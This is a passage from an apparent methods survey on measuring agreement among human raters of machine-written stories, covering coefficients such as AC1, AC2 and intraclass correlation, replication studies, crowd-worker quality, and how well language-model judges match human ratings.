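The formula assumes that the additional raters are as reliable as the existing ones, correlate with each other to the same degree, and make independent errors. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies it to a panel of five language models and treats the result as an upper estimate, because models from different developers aren't interchangeable. Human raters aren't quite interchangeable either. In HANNA, three people supplied more than 78% of the ratings, so the figure of 0.12 mostly describes them, and thirty new raters might be more reliable or less.

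The calculation also assumes that the stories differ as much as those in the original study. Suppose the variance between stories is 1 and the variance from raters and everything else is also 1, so that a single rater's reliability is 0.5. If the next study uses only good stories, whose quality has a variance of 0.25, reliability falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, even though the raters are just as careful. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues, who consider it well known that high reliability is very hard to achieve when the items are all much alike.

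The story generators in HANNA date from 2022 or earlier, and some wrote near-gibberish, which is easy to tell from good prose. Raters who compare today's better systems will probably agree less, but lower agreement alone won't show that they are doing a worse job.

### When nearly all scores are high

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed a coefficient, AC1, that stays high when raters use one category for nearly everything. It has the same form as kappa but a different value for chance agreement. If raters mark a share *p* of the steps, that value is

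*P*ₑ = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For the two raters who marked 6 steps each, *P*ₑ is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. Kappa for the same marks was 0.29.

Two people who each marked 6% of the steps at random would score 0.87, so a coefficient of 0.91 is less impressive than it seems. Menzner and Leidner point out this property and advise choosing a coefficient in advance instead of picking the most favourable one afterwards.

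Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel used AC1 to measure agreement between three people who checked 100 explanations that a language model had written for its story ratings. Agreement was highest, at 0.97, for poor syntax, which affected 2% of the explanations, and lowest, at 0.60, for claims the model didn't support with anything from the story, which affected 31%. If those percentages are the rates at which people marked each fault, random marking would have produced an AC1 of about 0.96 for syntax and 0.25 for unsupported claims, so the raters exceeded chance by more on unsupported claims.

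AC2 adapts AC1 to scales by giving partial credit for near misses. On a five-point scale, a common choice is to give two scores that differ by *d* points a credit of

*w* = 1 − (*d*/4)²

so that scores one point apart earn 0.94 and scores two points apart earn 0.75. *P*ₒ is the average credit. If π is the share of all ratings that fall on each point of the scale, *P*ₑ is

*P*ₑ = (*T* / 20) × Σ π(1 − π)

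where *T* is the sum of the credits for all 25 combinations of two scores, here 18.75.

Gupta, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative-UFET*, report AC2 for machine-written stories of ten sentences. They wanted the stories for research on how well programs identify what kind of person or thing a text refers to. In one version of the collection, the main character or object changes type during the story, and in the other it stays the same. Two people rated 100 stories from each version on six qualities, from 1 to 5. Three of these are the most useful here:

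| | Changing type: raters' averages | AC2 | Constant type: raters' averages | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4.53 and 4.32 | 0.89 | 4.42 and 4.42 | 0.78 |
| Plot | 3.95 and 4.01 | 0.86 | 4.43 and 3.99 | 0.71 |
| Creativity | 4.23 and 3.73 | 0.74 | 4.57 and 3.56 | 0.45 |

A story scored well for plot if it had a clear beginning, middle and end, logical causes and effects, and no contradictions. Gupta and colleagues chose AC2 because every rater gave mostly scores of 3 or higher, which makes the coefficient high almost automatically. This may be why the AC2 figures for plot seem far better than HANNA's 0.29 for coherence.

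Two people who rate plots without reading them could each give a 3 to a quarter of the stories, a 4 to half and a 5 to a quarter, in random order. Both would average 4.0, and their scores would be identical for 37.5% of the stories, one point apart for 50% and two points apart for 12.5%.

*P*ₒ = 0.375 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9375 + 0.125 × 0.75 = 0.94

*P*ₑ = 0.9375 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.59

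AC2 is therefore (0.94 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.85. If the credits fell linearly with distance instead of with its square, AC2 would be 0.65. Weighted kappa would be 0 with either set of credits.

The Narrative-UFET raters may have distinguished better plots from worse ones, but an AC2 of 0.86 can't show whether they did. A small table of how often each pair of scores occurred would show it.

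AC2 was still a reasonable choice for Gupta and colleagues. They needed to know whether the stories were good enough to use, and two raters who both give nearly every story a 4 or a 5 agree that they are. AC2 also fell where the raters used the scale differently, as with creativity in the constant-type stories, where their averages were a full point apart. Ranking plots requires a different kind of evidence.

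Gupta and colleagues describe most of their agreement as "substantial to almost perfect", using labels that Landis and Koch devised for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using these labels for AC1, because its values aren't comparable with kappa's. The same problem applies to AC2.

### Running a study again

A coefficient shows how well one group of raters agreed with each other. Someone has to repeat the study with different raters to find out whether they would reach the same verdicts.

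In *Same Trends, Different Answers*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2023) repeated the human evaluation from a 2022 study by Chakrabarty, Choi and Shwartz. The original raters read short narratives that ended in an idiom or a simile, such as a camp that was "like a cemetery". They then judged whether each of several continuations, written by people or by one of three language models, was plausible. There were 25 narratives with idioms and 25 with similes, and three people judged each.

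The reproduction used the same texts and questions but raised the pay from $0.50 to $2.21 per narrative. It also had 75 raters for each task, whereas the original study had four for the whole idiom task and seven for the simile task.

The original paper reports an alpha of 0.68. When the new team recalculated it from the original answers, they got 0.33, and for their own raters they got 0.11. More than half of the apparent drop from 0.68 to 0.11 comes from the calculation rather than the raters. The team suggests that the original calculation may have handled repeated ratings by the same person differently.

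The two studies' majority verdicts also differed, on 38.7% of the continuations for idioms and 34% of those for similes. For the idiom continuations written by the three language models, they differed on an average of 43%. If the two sets of verdicts had been unrelated, with each study keeping its own rate of "plausible" answers, they would have differed on about 44%. The original verdicts on these 75 continuations were therefore almost no help in predicting the new ones.

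The team nevertheless concludes that the overall trends held, because the same models came out ahead. That is true for idioms, where a model with extra information about the context led in both studies. The evidence is weaker for similes. The winning model's original score was 76%, but the team calculated only 60% from the original answers, which would tie it with the simplest model. In the reproduction it led by 80% to 72%, a difference of two narratives out of 25. The human-written continuations scored highest on both tasks in the original study, but in the reproduction they scored 68% on each and at least one model beat them.

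### Choosing and comparing coefficients

| Rating task | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters mark faulty steps | Cohen's kappa, with F1 for the overlap | One mark can change the result greatly |
| Several raters choose an outline or answer yes or no | Fleiss' kappa, or alpha if answers are missing | Kappa depends on how the researcher records choices |
| Raters highlight passages of any length in a story | F1, or gamma, which aligns the passages before comparing them | Raters may highlight the same fault with different boundaries |
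| Raters score outlines on a scale | Alpha with squared differences, or ICC(2,1) | Both fall when the outlines are much alike |
| The study uses the average of several scores | ICC(2,*k*) | It is higher than the figure for one rater |
| Nearly all the scores are high | AC2, with the full table of scores | Random scores can also produce a high value |

Agreement figures from different studies are comparable only if the coefficient, the number of raters and how much the material varies are similar. HANNA's 0.29 for coherence and Narrative-UFET's 0.86 for plot differ in all three respects, so they don't show which raters agreed more.

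Liu and colleagues compare agreement on their retold five-sentence stories with agreement in HANNA. This comparison is fairer because both studies used three raters and ICC(2,*k*). Agreement in the newer study was 0.67 for rationality, which covers causal gaps, and 0.36 for logic, which covers contradictions, compared with 0.29 for coherence in HANNA. But the newer stories were much shorter and were rated on a three-point scale instead of a five-point one, so the higher figures don't prove that the newer study's questions were better.

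The comparison between rationality and logic within the study is sounder because the same people rated the same stories. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single rater's reliability was about 0.40 for rationality (causal gaps) and 0.16 for logic (contradictions). Contradictions may be harder to judge, but the figure for logic would also be lower if the stories differed less in logic than in rationality.

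### Agreement and validity

Validity is the degree to which ratings measure what they are supposed to measure. James stresses that agreement doesn't establish validity, since raters can apply a scheme consistently and still be wrong.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports the reliability of two panels that rated the consistency of texts other than stories. The average rating had a reliability of 0.96 for three experts and 0.83 for five crowd workers. Both figures are high, but each measures agreement within one panel, so the two panels could still mean different things by "consistency".

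Low agreement doesn't prove that ratings are wrong, either. Suppose all ten steps that A or B marked in the 100-step outline really are faulty. Every mark is then correct, but kappa is still 0.29 because each rater missed faults that the other found.

We can use the small overlap to estimate how many faults both raters missed. B found 2 of the 6 faults that A found, or one in three. If B's 6 faults are also one in three of all the faults, the outline has 18, and both raters missed 8 of them. This assumes that B was as likely to notice a fault that A missed as one that A found. Some faults are hard for everyone to notice, so the true total is probably higher.

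This reasoning can fail because two people can overlook a fault for the same reason. If A and B had marked the same 6 steps, kappa would be 1 and the reasoning would imply that they had missed nothing, even if both had missed the same faults. For example, viewers of *Titanic* who don't know when Lake Wissota was created will all accept Jack's story about fishing there. James adds that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which can increase agreement for the wrong reasons. Raters in a hurry may all notice the obvious faults and miss the rest.

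To detect errors that raters all miss, researchers need to compare the ratings with something other than more ratings of the same kind. In the FlawedFictions study, the team could measure the English majors' recall, which was 0.64, because they knew which stories contained a planted error. Agreement between the students could not have shown how many errors they had missed.

The corrected lighthouse outline still has no step in which Mara lights the lamp, but raters who can mark only existing steps may all mark no errors. Their raw agreement would then be 100%, and kappa would be undefined because its formula would divide zero by zero.

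## Who the raters are and why they disagree

Suppose two people read a novel based on the lighthouse outline. One marks the harbour master's gift of his boat as a fault, and the other doesn't. The second reader may have skimmed the scene, or forgotten learning in an earlier chapter that the harbour master hates Mara. Perhaps this reader took "fault" to mean only contradictions, marks few faults in any book, or likes stories that leave motives open. An agreement coefficient is the same in all these cases, but each calls for a different response from the researcher.

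### Crowd workers and English teachers

Story researchers have often hired crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used such workers to judge stories, puns, metaphors and similar texts. The most common format was a five-point scale, usually with labels only at the two ends. Thirty-two papers didn't report what qualifications the workers needed, 35 didn't report the pay, and 14 didn't report how many people rated each text. All the texts were in English, but only 11 papers mentioned restricting the task to workers in English-speaking countries or testing the workers' English.

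Newer papers report more but still leave out a lot. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described recruitment for 90% of the tasks, but mentioned training for only 19% and released guidelines for 34%. Studies that evaluated model output gave less detail than studies that built datasets.

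Karpinska and colleagues then tested the usual design. For each of 200 prompts from an online writing forum, they took one story by a forum member and one by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and cut both to 150 words or fewer. Three crowd workers scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The workers earned $0.20 a story and had to live in an English-speaking country and have a good record on the crowdsourcing site. Three English teachers did the same task.

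| Raters | Coherence: human stories | Coherence: GPT-2 | Relevance: human stories | Relevance: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who saw one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers who saw both together | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| English teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the top row come from repeating the task on three days with different workers. Depending on the day, GPT-2's stories seemed either clearly less coherent than the human ones or about as coherent. When workers saw both stories for a prompt together, they scored GPT-2's much lower on everything except grammar.

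Many workers hardly read the stories. The site recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but the times between submissions put the true average at 22 seconds and the median at 13. On average, 42% of the ratings in an experiment came from workers who spent a median of under 40 seconds per story. Removing these workers from one day's results raised the coherence score of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' score. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on a human-written story and 87 on one by GPT-2. They took longer on GPT-2's stories because they tried to work out what the author of a strange passage had meant.

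Karpinska and colleagues conclude that researchers should use experts where possible. But their comparison slightly favours the teachers, who rated all the human stories and then, a week later, all the GPT-2 ones. This gave them a standard for judging GPT-2 that most of the crowd workers lacked. A fairer comparison is with the workers who saw both kinds of story. Those workers scored the human stories 0.44 points higher for coherence than the GPT-2 ones, and the teachers scored them 0.65 points higher. The teachers still distinguished the two kinds more sharply, but the difference between teachers and workers was smaller than when workers rated each kind separately.

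The teachers didn't agree much about individual stories either. Their alpha for coherence was 0.14 on the human stories, the same as the crowd workers' highest alpha on any day, and 0.17 on GPT-2's. They agreed more, at 0.54, about whether GPT-2's stories were relevant to the prompt, probably because many of the stories strayed from it within a few sentences.

### After GPT-2

Current models rarely wander off like that, and a 150-word excerpt has little room for the mistakes they still make. A rater now has to notice that a character knows something she couldn't have learned, or that a rescue several chapters ago should have changed how someone behaves. Karpinska and colleagues' raters never had to do this, so the study doesn't show whether teachers would do it better than crowd workers. The English majors who searched for planted plot holes missed more than a third of the flawed stories.

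Comparing machine-written stories with human ones has also become less useful as a check on raters. In 2021, a rater who preferred GPT-2's story had probably not read it properly. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) re-analysed a study in which 68 business students scored short film synopses. The scores favoured a small language model over average human writers in 57.6% of comparisons. Rejecting raters who prefer the machine's text would now exclude people for their taste. A better check is to compare a sound plot with a deliberately damaged copy, because the researcher knows which one has the fault.

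### Telling the causes apart

Each cause of disagreement leaves different traces, if the study collects the right data:

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Plant an obvious contradiction in neighbouring passages | The rater misses it |
| Limited memory | Also plant one in passages far apart | The rater catches the near one but misses the distant one |
| Unclear criteria | Ask for written reasons, then reword the instructions | Raters define the criterion differently, and agree more after the rewording |
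| Strictness | Compare how many faults each rater marks in two halves of the data | The same people mark the most faults in both halves |
| Different ideas of a good story | Repeat some ratings and ask for reasons | Raters repeat their verdicts and value different qualities |

Test items can also come from the material itself. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of how people label quotations about vaccination, reused four quotations on which earlier raters had agreed strongly. Such items catch raters who aren't reading, but they don't test memory. That requires a long text with a fault that raters can notice only by connecting two passages that are far apart.

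Repeat ratings separate slips from lasting differences. In the formula for the intraclass correlation, *V*(rest) includes both slips and each rater's taste for particular outlines. If someone rates the same outline twice, only the slip changes, so the average squared difference between the two scores is 2*V*(slips). Suppose *V*(rest) is 0.6 and the average squared difference between repeated scores is 0.4. Then *V*(slips) is 0.2, and taste accounts for the remaining 0.4. "Taste" here includes any stable reaction to that outline, even a misunderstanding that the rater repeats. Raters need time to forget their first score before rating again, or they will seem more consistent than they are.

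Karpinska and colleagues had two of the teachers rescore 60 cases on which the two had disagreed most, without seeing their earlier scores. In about 20% of the cases, the disagreement was due to an honest mistake. That share probably doesn't apply to ordinary stories, since mistakes are most likely where disagreements are largest.

In the other cases, the teachers explained their scores to each other. Some disagreements came from knowledge that only one of them had. Others came from the criteria. For example, one teacher gave a story in slang a low score for grammar, while the other gave it a high one because slang suited the prompt. Both had read carefully, but the instructions didn't cover such cases. Liu and colleagues' raters had a similar problem when they tagged the stages of a narrative. They often disagreed about whether a story opened in a stable situation or in a disruption.

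Checking whether different groups disagree about the same texts can also help explain why raters disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 crowd workers label texts from political and social research. The workers disagreed more on texts that had divided language models or other human raters. Carelessness would spread errors more evenly, so this pattern suggests that the texts or the instructions were ambiguous.

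### Strictness in the ARGUS study

In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) tested whether some raters are consistently stricter than others. Seven students marked whether each of 620 posts and comments from an online debating forum contained a story, without judging the story's quality. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.40. The team then split the texts randomly into two halves and ranked the students in each half by how often they answered "story". The order was the same in both halves. Two random orders of seven people would match once in 5,040 times.

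Nabhani and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects lasting differences in perspective and not random error. The evidence for lasting differences in perspective is strong, but it doesn't rule out random error. Someone who answered "story" to 60% of the texts at random would do so at about the same rate in both halves, and would keep their place in the ranking. To rule out random answering, the study would have to show that the students gave the same answers to the same texts a second time.

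The team also sorted the students into two groups by how well they agreed, which raised kappa to 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other. Some increase was inevitable because the team used the same answers to form the groups and to measure agreement within them. A better test would form the groups using half of the texts and measure agreement on the other half.

A strict rater does little harm if every rater scores every outline, or if raters choose between two texts, because a strict rater is strict about all the texts.

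### Different standards behind split votes

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (September 2026, with a fuller version in November), readers hardly agreed even when choosing between two texts. The study compared models trained to reason at length with models that were not. Seven students of English or psychology, picked from 70 applicants, read 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each. Both stories in a pair came from the same premise, and the pairs compared either GPT-5 with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The students chose the better story on five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, and then overall. They could also write comments.

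Alpha averaged 0.070 across the six questions. Two readers chose the same story on overall preference 51.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Narrative complexity, the quality closest to plot, had the lowest alpha, at 0.018. None of the questions covered contradictions or missing causes.

The readers' comments show that they applied different standards. They split 4–3 over two stories written from a premise about a minor god whose humble shrine a girl visits every year until she is old. One reader preferred the first story because it was "straightforward in depicting the stages of life", while another chose the second because it went deeper into the god's character. In another 4–3 split, two readers made much the same observation about one story. One called it "like a prologue" but still preferred it, while the other rejected it because it seemed to set up a story that never followed.

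Written reasons can also reveal possible voting mistakes. In a third 4–3 split, a reader voted for the first story but commented that it was predictable and that the second felt truer to human psychology. The reader may have preferred the first story for some other reason, or may have clicked the wrong button, in which case the vote should have been 5–2 for the second.

The November version of the study argues that the low agreement reflects real differences in taste, but some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. All seven readers agreed on three pairs, which the paper attributes to clear differences in quality, but seven people choosing by coin toss would all agree on about one pair in 60. The paper also notes that most readers' overall choices matched their choices on at least one specific quality fairly well. But readers answered all six questions about a pair together, so someone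 who picked a favourite on a whim could have chosen it for every question.

Individual readers' tendencies are better evidence. One reader chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs, although the study hid which model had written which story and varied their order. Random choices would usually give between 37% and 63%, so this reader was clearly responding to something in the stories, if only to their style. Another reader chose the reasoning model's story in 37% of pairs, which is at the low end of what chance would usually give. Nobody read the same pair twice, so the study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement was taste and how much was noise.

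The stories were also similar in quality, which usually lowers agreement and probably did here. An earlier study used the same five qualities but mixed human stories with the output of much weaker models. The average of five readers had a reliability of 0.60 in that study, compared with about 0.27 for these pairs. Part of the drop may come from replacing a five-point scale with a choice between two stories.

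Marco and colleagues looked for patterns of taste in a larger group, combining five collections with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of topics and changes of mood, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two clusters: one with most of the ordinary readers, for whom sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most, and one with most of the critics and professional writers, for whom themes, rhetorical variety and shifts of feeling mattered more.

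This could explain why studies with critics tend to favour human authors more than studies with ordinary readers do. But the two groups read different collections. The critics compared machines with *New Yorker* authors or an established novelist, while the business students compared a machine with average writers. The clusters may therefore partly reflect the stories rather than the readers. Settling this would require both groups to read the same stories. The clusters also don't show whether critics care more about plot holes, because none of the 17 features detects a plot that contradicts itself.

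### What training, experts and discussion can do

Training helps raters learn the scale. The teachers who rated stories for Karpinska and colleagues said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most crowd workers rated only one or two. Practice stories that don't count towards the results would give all raters the same preparation. But training doesn't remove differences of taste. The readers of the 60 story pairs had all taken part in an introductory session on the five qualities, and they still hardly agreed.

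Worked examples can make a criterion clearer, especially in borderline cases. For a criterion about unexplained consequences, the instructions could show that a storm needs no cause but a gift from an enemy needs a motive. But raters may then learn to reproduce the researcher's opinion, which would raise agreement even if ordinary readers wouldn't mind the unexplained gift. Examples are safer for questions of definition, such as whether a missing motive counts as a contradiction, than for questions of quality.

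Hiring experts adds less to the cost than researchers may expect. Karpinska and colleagues paid $187.50 for three teachers to rate 200 stories, and $144 for crowd workers. Teachers hired through a freelance website cost $262.50 and also rated the human stories more coherent than GPT-2's, by 4.55 to 3.99. Experts are a good choice for finding faults, but whether they should also choose the better story depends on the intended readers, since a critic's preference may be a poor guide to what a business student will enjoy.

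Discussion resolves many disagreements. The two teachers reached a consensus on 80% of the stories they discussed, and differences in strictness explained the rest. Discussion works well when one person can point to a passage that the other overlooked. On matters of taste, the more confident person's score may prevail. Researchers should therefore keep the scores from before the discussion as well as the agreed ones.

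A study can also publish how the votes were divided, because the majority choice alone does not show how easily another panel could reverse it. If four of seven readers prefer one story, and the same share of all readers would, most of a new panel of seven would still prefer the other story about 35% of the time. The two versions of the psychological depth study show how much a result can depend on a small panel. At one setting, readers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o in 60% of votes. The September version gave this figure a 95% interval of 52.6% to 69.5%, but the November version widened it to 43.4% to 77.5%, which includes an even split.

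More readers would narrow the interval but cost more. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), a study of story generation, did not ask people which method's stories they preferred, because disagreement among them would have made reliable estimates too expensive. Instead, it used ten people to check an automatic measure and then compared the methods with that measure.

### Raters who use chatbots

Some paid raters now get a language model to do the work, as some of FACTTRACK's annotators did. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model, based on these records and participants' own admissions, but could not confirm individual cases. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a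 survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models to answer open-ended questions.

The usual checks may not catch raters who use AI. Suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, so rejecting the fastest raters wouldn't remove them. A chatbot could also spot a planted contradiction, making the rater seem unusually careful, and it can easily generate written reasons. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and pasting, and telling participants plainly not to use AI. When they told a group of 50 on Prolific not to use it, they suspected nobody of doing so, although the usual rate there would have produced only about four cases.

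Chatbot answers can also make raters seem to agree more than they do. In the survey, the suspected chatbot answers resembled each other more than the other participants' answers did. If three raters paste the lighthouse outline into the same chatbot, they may agree perfectly about the harbour master even though none of them has read about him.

### When disagreement is information

Marco and colleagues argue that studies should measure how readers differ, and that averaging wrongly treats these differences as noise. If half the readers love a slow opening and rate it 5, while the other half are bored and rate it 1, the average of 3 matches no reader's opinion. An author would learn more from knowing that the opening divides readers and which ones it bores.

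The opposite view is that a contradiction is either there or not. If three of ten raters notice that Mara uses a key that is at the bottom of the sea, the other seven have missed an error. A majority vote would declare the outline consistent, and reporting the 7–3 split as a difference of opinion would be little better. Researchers might also excuse a careless panel by calling it diverse.

This view is right about most contradictions, but readers also bring their own beliefs to a story. Someone may have noticed the problem and assumed that Mara dived for the key. The researcher can check by showing steps 1 and 5 to the seven raters who marked nothing and asking whether both can be true. Those who now see a conflict had overlooked it, so they shouldn't be counted as having judged the plot consistent. Those who still see none can explain how Mara got the key back, and other raters can judge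 whether the outline allows that explanation.

The harbour master's gift is different because readers can know all the facts and still disagree about whether he needs a reason for it. If six of ten readers want one after rereading the outline, the useful result is the six-to-four split and the reasons each group gives.

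## Language models as judges, compared with human raters

Human panels are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the judge instead. How well its ratings agree with human ratings depends heavily on whether researchers compare them for single stories or for whole systems.

### Single stories and whole systems

Suppose three systems each write an outline for the same four premises, and a human panel and a model judge both score all twelve outlines from 1 to 5:

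| | Panel's scores | Panel's average | Judge's scores | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4.00 | 4, 5, 3, 5 | 4.25 |
| System B | 4, 2, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3, 3, 4, 2 | 3.00 |
| System C | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 2.00 | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 1.75 |

If the panel is right, the judge gets every score wrong but still ranks the systems correctly. Some of its scores are too high and others too low, so the errors nearly cancel in the averages. Its *system-level* agreement with the panel is perfect, but its *story-level* agreement is poor.

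The correlation across the twelve pairs of scores is 0.48, but all of it comes from differences between the systems, so it is not evidence of story-level agreement. An author who used this judge to choose among system A's four outlines would do slightly worse than picking at random, because one of the two outlines the judge rates highest is the one the panel liked least.

Averaging removes only the errors that vary from outline to outline. If the judge also added two points to each of system C's outlines because of their prose style, C would average 3.75 and overtake B, and scoring more outlines would not correct this.

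### The 2024 results

In 2024, Chhun and colleagues found that language models agreed well with human raters about the systems that produced the HANNA stories, but poorly about individual stories. Four models rated all 1,056 stories on the same six criteria as the human raters. The team measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which reflects how often two sets of scores put a pair of items in the same order. For the best judge, Beluga-13B, the average correlation with the human ratings was 0.25 across single stories and 0.70 across systems, compared with 0.73 across systems for an individual human rater. The 0.25 covers stories from all the systems together, so part of it may reflect differences between systems, as in the example.

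The system-level result is less certain than it looks because it comes from only about ten programs. The best older metric reached 0.57, and the statistical evidence that Beluga-13B outperformed it was weak.

Beluga-13B's three ratings of each story's coherence were also very consistent, with a reliability of 0.93, compared with 0.29 for the three human raters. This shows that the model repeats its answers, but not that they are accurate, since a program that scored stories by length alone would be perfectly consistent.

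The judge's explanations were a poor guide to its scores, and 31% of them cited nothing from the story. When the prompt included the human raters' guidelines and asked for an explanation, 40% of the ratings came without one. Adding the guidelines also lowered the models' agreement with people.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues compared Gemini-3-Flash's ratings of their retold five-sentence stories with the median ratings of three people. The correlation was 0.34 for logic (contradictions) and 0.39 for rationality (causal gaps). When each person was compared with the median of the other two, the average correlation was 0.24 for logic and 0.46 for rationality. Gemini therefore agreed with the human raters more than the average person did on contradictions, but less on causal gaps. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because the median of three ratings is steadier than the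 median of two.

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a 2024 prompting method in which a model draws a graph of a story's causes before scoring it. The method raised the correlation between the model's scores and human ratings by a relative 3.6% to 16.6%, so a correlation of 0.40 would rise to between 0.41 and 0.47.

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* compared a language model judge with human raters on 15 longer stories. The judge's plot scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the human scores. Its overall scores for the three writing systems were 5 to 6 points out of 100 higher than the human scores but put the systems in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in six.

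The largest test, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), uses 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with a record of which story in each pair people preferred. The best general-purpose model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched the human preference on 73% of pairs, and judges trained on such preferences matched it on 78%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

Whether 73% is good enough for comparing systems depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong. Suppose people prefer system A's story in 65% of pairs. If the judge is right 73% of the time whichever story people prefer, it will choose A's story in

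0.65 × 0.73 + 0.35 × 0.27 = 57%

of pairs. A still wins, by a smaller margin. But suppose the judge favours system B's style, so that it is right in 60% of the pairs where people prefer A and 97% of those where they prefer B. Its overall accuracy is still 73%, but it now chooses A in only

0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.03 = 40%

of pairs, so B wins.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found that some language models rank chatbots much as users do, while others don't. Five models each judged 4,000 pairs of answers from general chatbot conversations, and their choices were compared with users' votes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with the votes, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, but each ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as the users did. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, got 15 of the 36 wrong, little better than guessing. Two larger Claude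 models got 6 wrong, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily match human preferences more closely. The low kappas are partly due to the votes themselves, since only one user voted on each pair of answers.

### A preference for machine-written stories

The bias that matters most for story research is a preference for model-written text. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had people and a model judge rate 100 human-written and 100 machine-written short stories on eleven qualities, with authorship hidden from both. The human ratings showed a statistically significant difference on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the machine-written stories. The model judge rated the machine-written stories higher on all eleven. On six of them, including creativity and effectiveness,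 it gave every machine-written story a perfect 5, so those scores could not distinguish between the five models that wrote the stories.

The judge did little better on the human-written stories alone. Its Kendall correlation with the human raters ranged from 0.01 for surprise to 0.31 for elaboration. None of the eleven qualities is plot coherence, but surprise depends on plot, and the judge's surprise scores were useless for predicting the human ones.

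Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, examined EQ-Bench, a popular creative-writing benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4 scores stories against 22 criteria. Stories from *The New Yorker* scored 78.6, compared with 60.9 and 45.8 for two collections of amateur fiction, so the judge does distinguish better human writing from worse. But it gave GPT-5.2 83.8. Sui and colleagues find it implausible that a model writing in one pass could surpass the magazine's writers. They may be right, but they rely on the magazine's reputation, not on readers' comparisons of the same stories. Some readers do prefer machine-written stories, including the business students in Marco and colleagues' re-analysis.

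These results also cast doubt on the HANNA judges' ratings of newer models, which Chhun and colleagues collected after testing the judges on older programs. One judge, Beluga-13B, gave Llama-30B's stories 4.38 for coherence and the human writers' stories 3.55. A judge can rank weak programs correctly and still overrate fluent ones, so Beluga-13B's success with the older programs is little evidence that Llama-30B's stories are more coherent than the human ones.

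### PLOTTER and the five screenwriters

One of the best published results for a model judge comes from the evaluation of PLOTTER, the system that repairs a graph of plot events before writing a script. Gu and colleagues hired five professional screenwriters, who agreed with each other at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.688. GPT-4.1 agreed with the screenwriters' majority verdict 90.2% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.834).

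This doesn't mean that the model judged better than the screenwriters. A majority is more reliable than any of its members, so anyone with reasonable judgment will agree with it more than with an individual. Suppose there are two equally common answers and each screenwriter independently gets 91.5% of them right. Two screenwriters then agree on

0.915² + 0.085² = 84.4%

of the scripts, which gives a kappa of about 0.69, as in the study. The majority of five is right 99.5% of the time. A sixth screenwriter, no better than the rest, would agree with it on about 91% of scripts, with a kappa of 0.82. These are almost exactly GPT-4.1's figures. The real task had three possible answers and the screenwriters' errors were probably related, so the match is only rough, but it suggests that GPT-4.1 did about as well as one more screenwriter.

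In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison for software tasks such as summarising code. They compare each human rater with the median of the others and hold the judge to that standard. The best judges from three earlier studies all fell short of it overall. Selecting items on which raters disagree lowers those raters' agreement without affecting an outsider's, so some judges had seemed to beat people on those items. When He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the judge's place, that person also seemed to beat the others. The same method would suit PLOTTER, where each screenwriter could be compared with the other four.

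The judge behind the 90.2% agreement compared scripts on five dimensions: narrative, thematic expression, characterization, dramatic engagement and fidelity to the premise. "Narrative" combines smooth causal transitions, logical consistency and a complete dramatic arc. Gu and colleagues don't report how many scripts the screenwriters compared. They also don't report agreement on each dimension, so the judge could have done worse on plot logic than on the rest.

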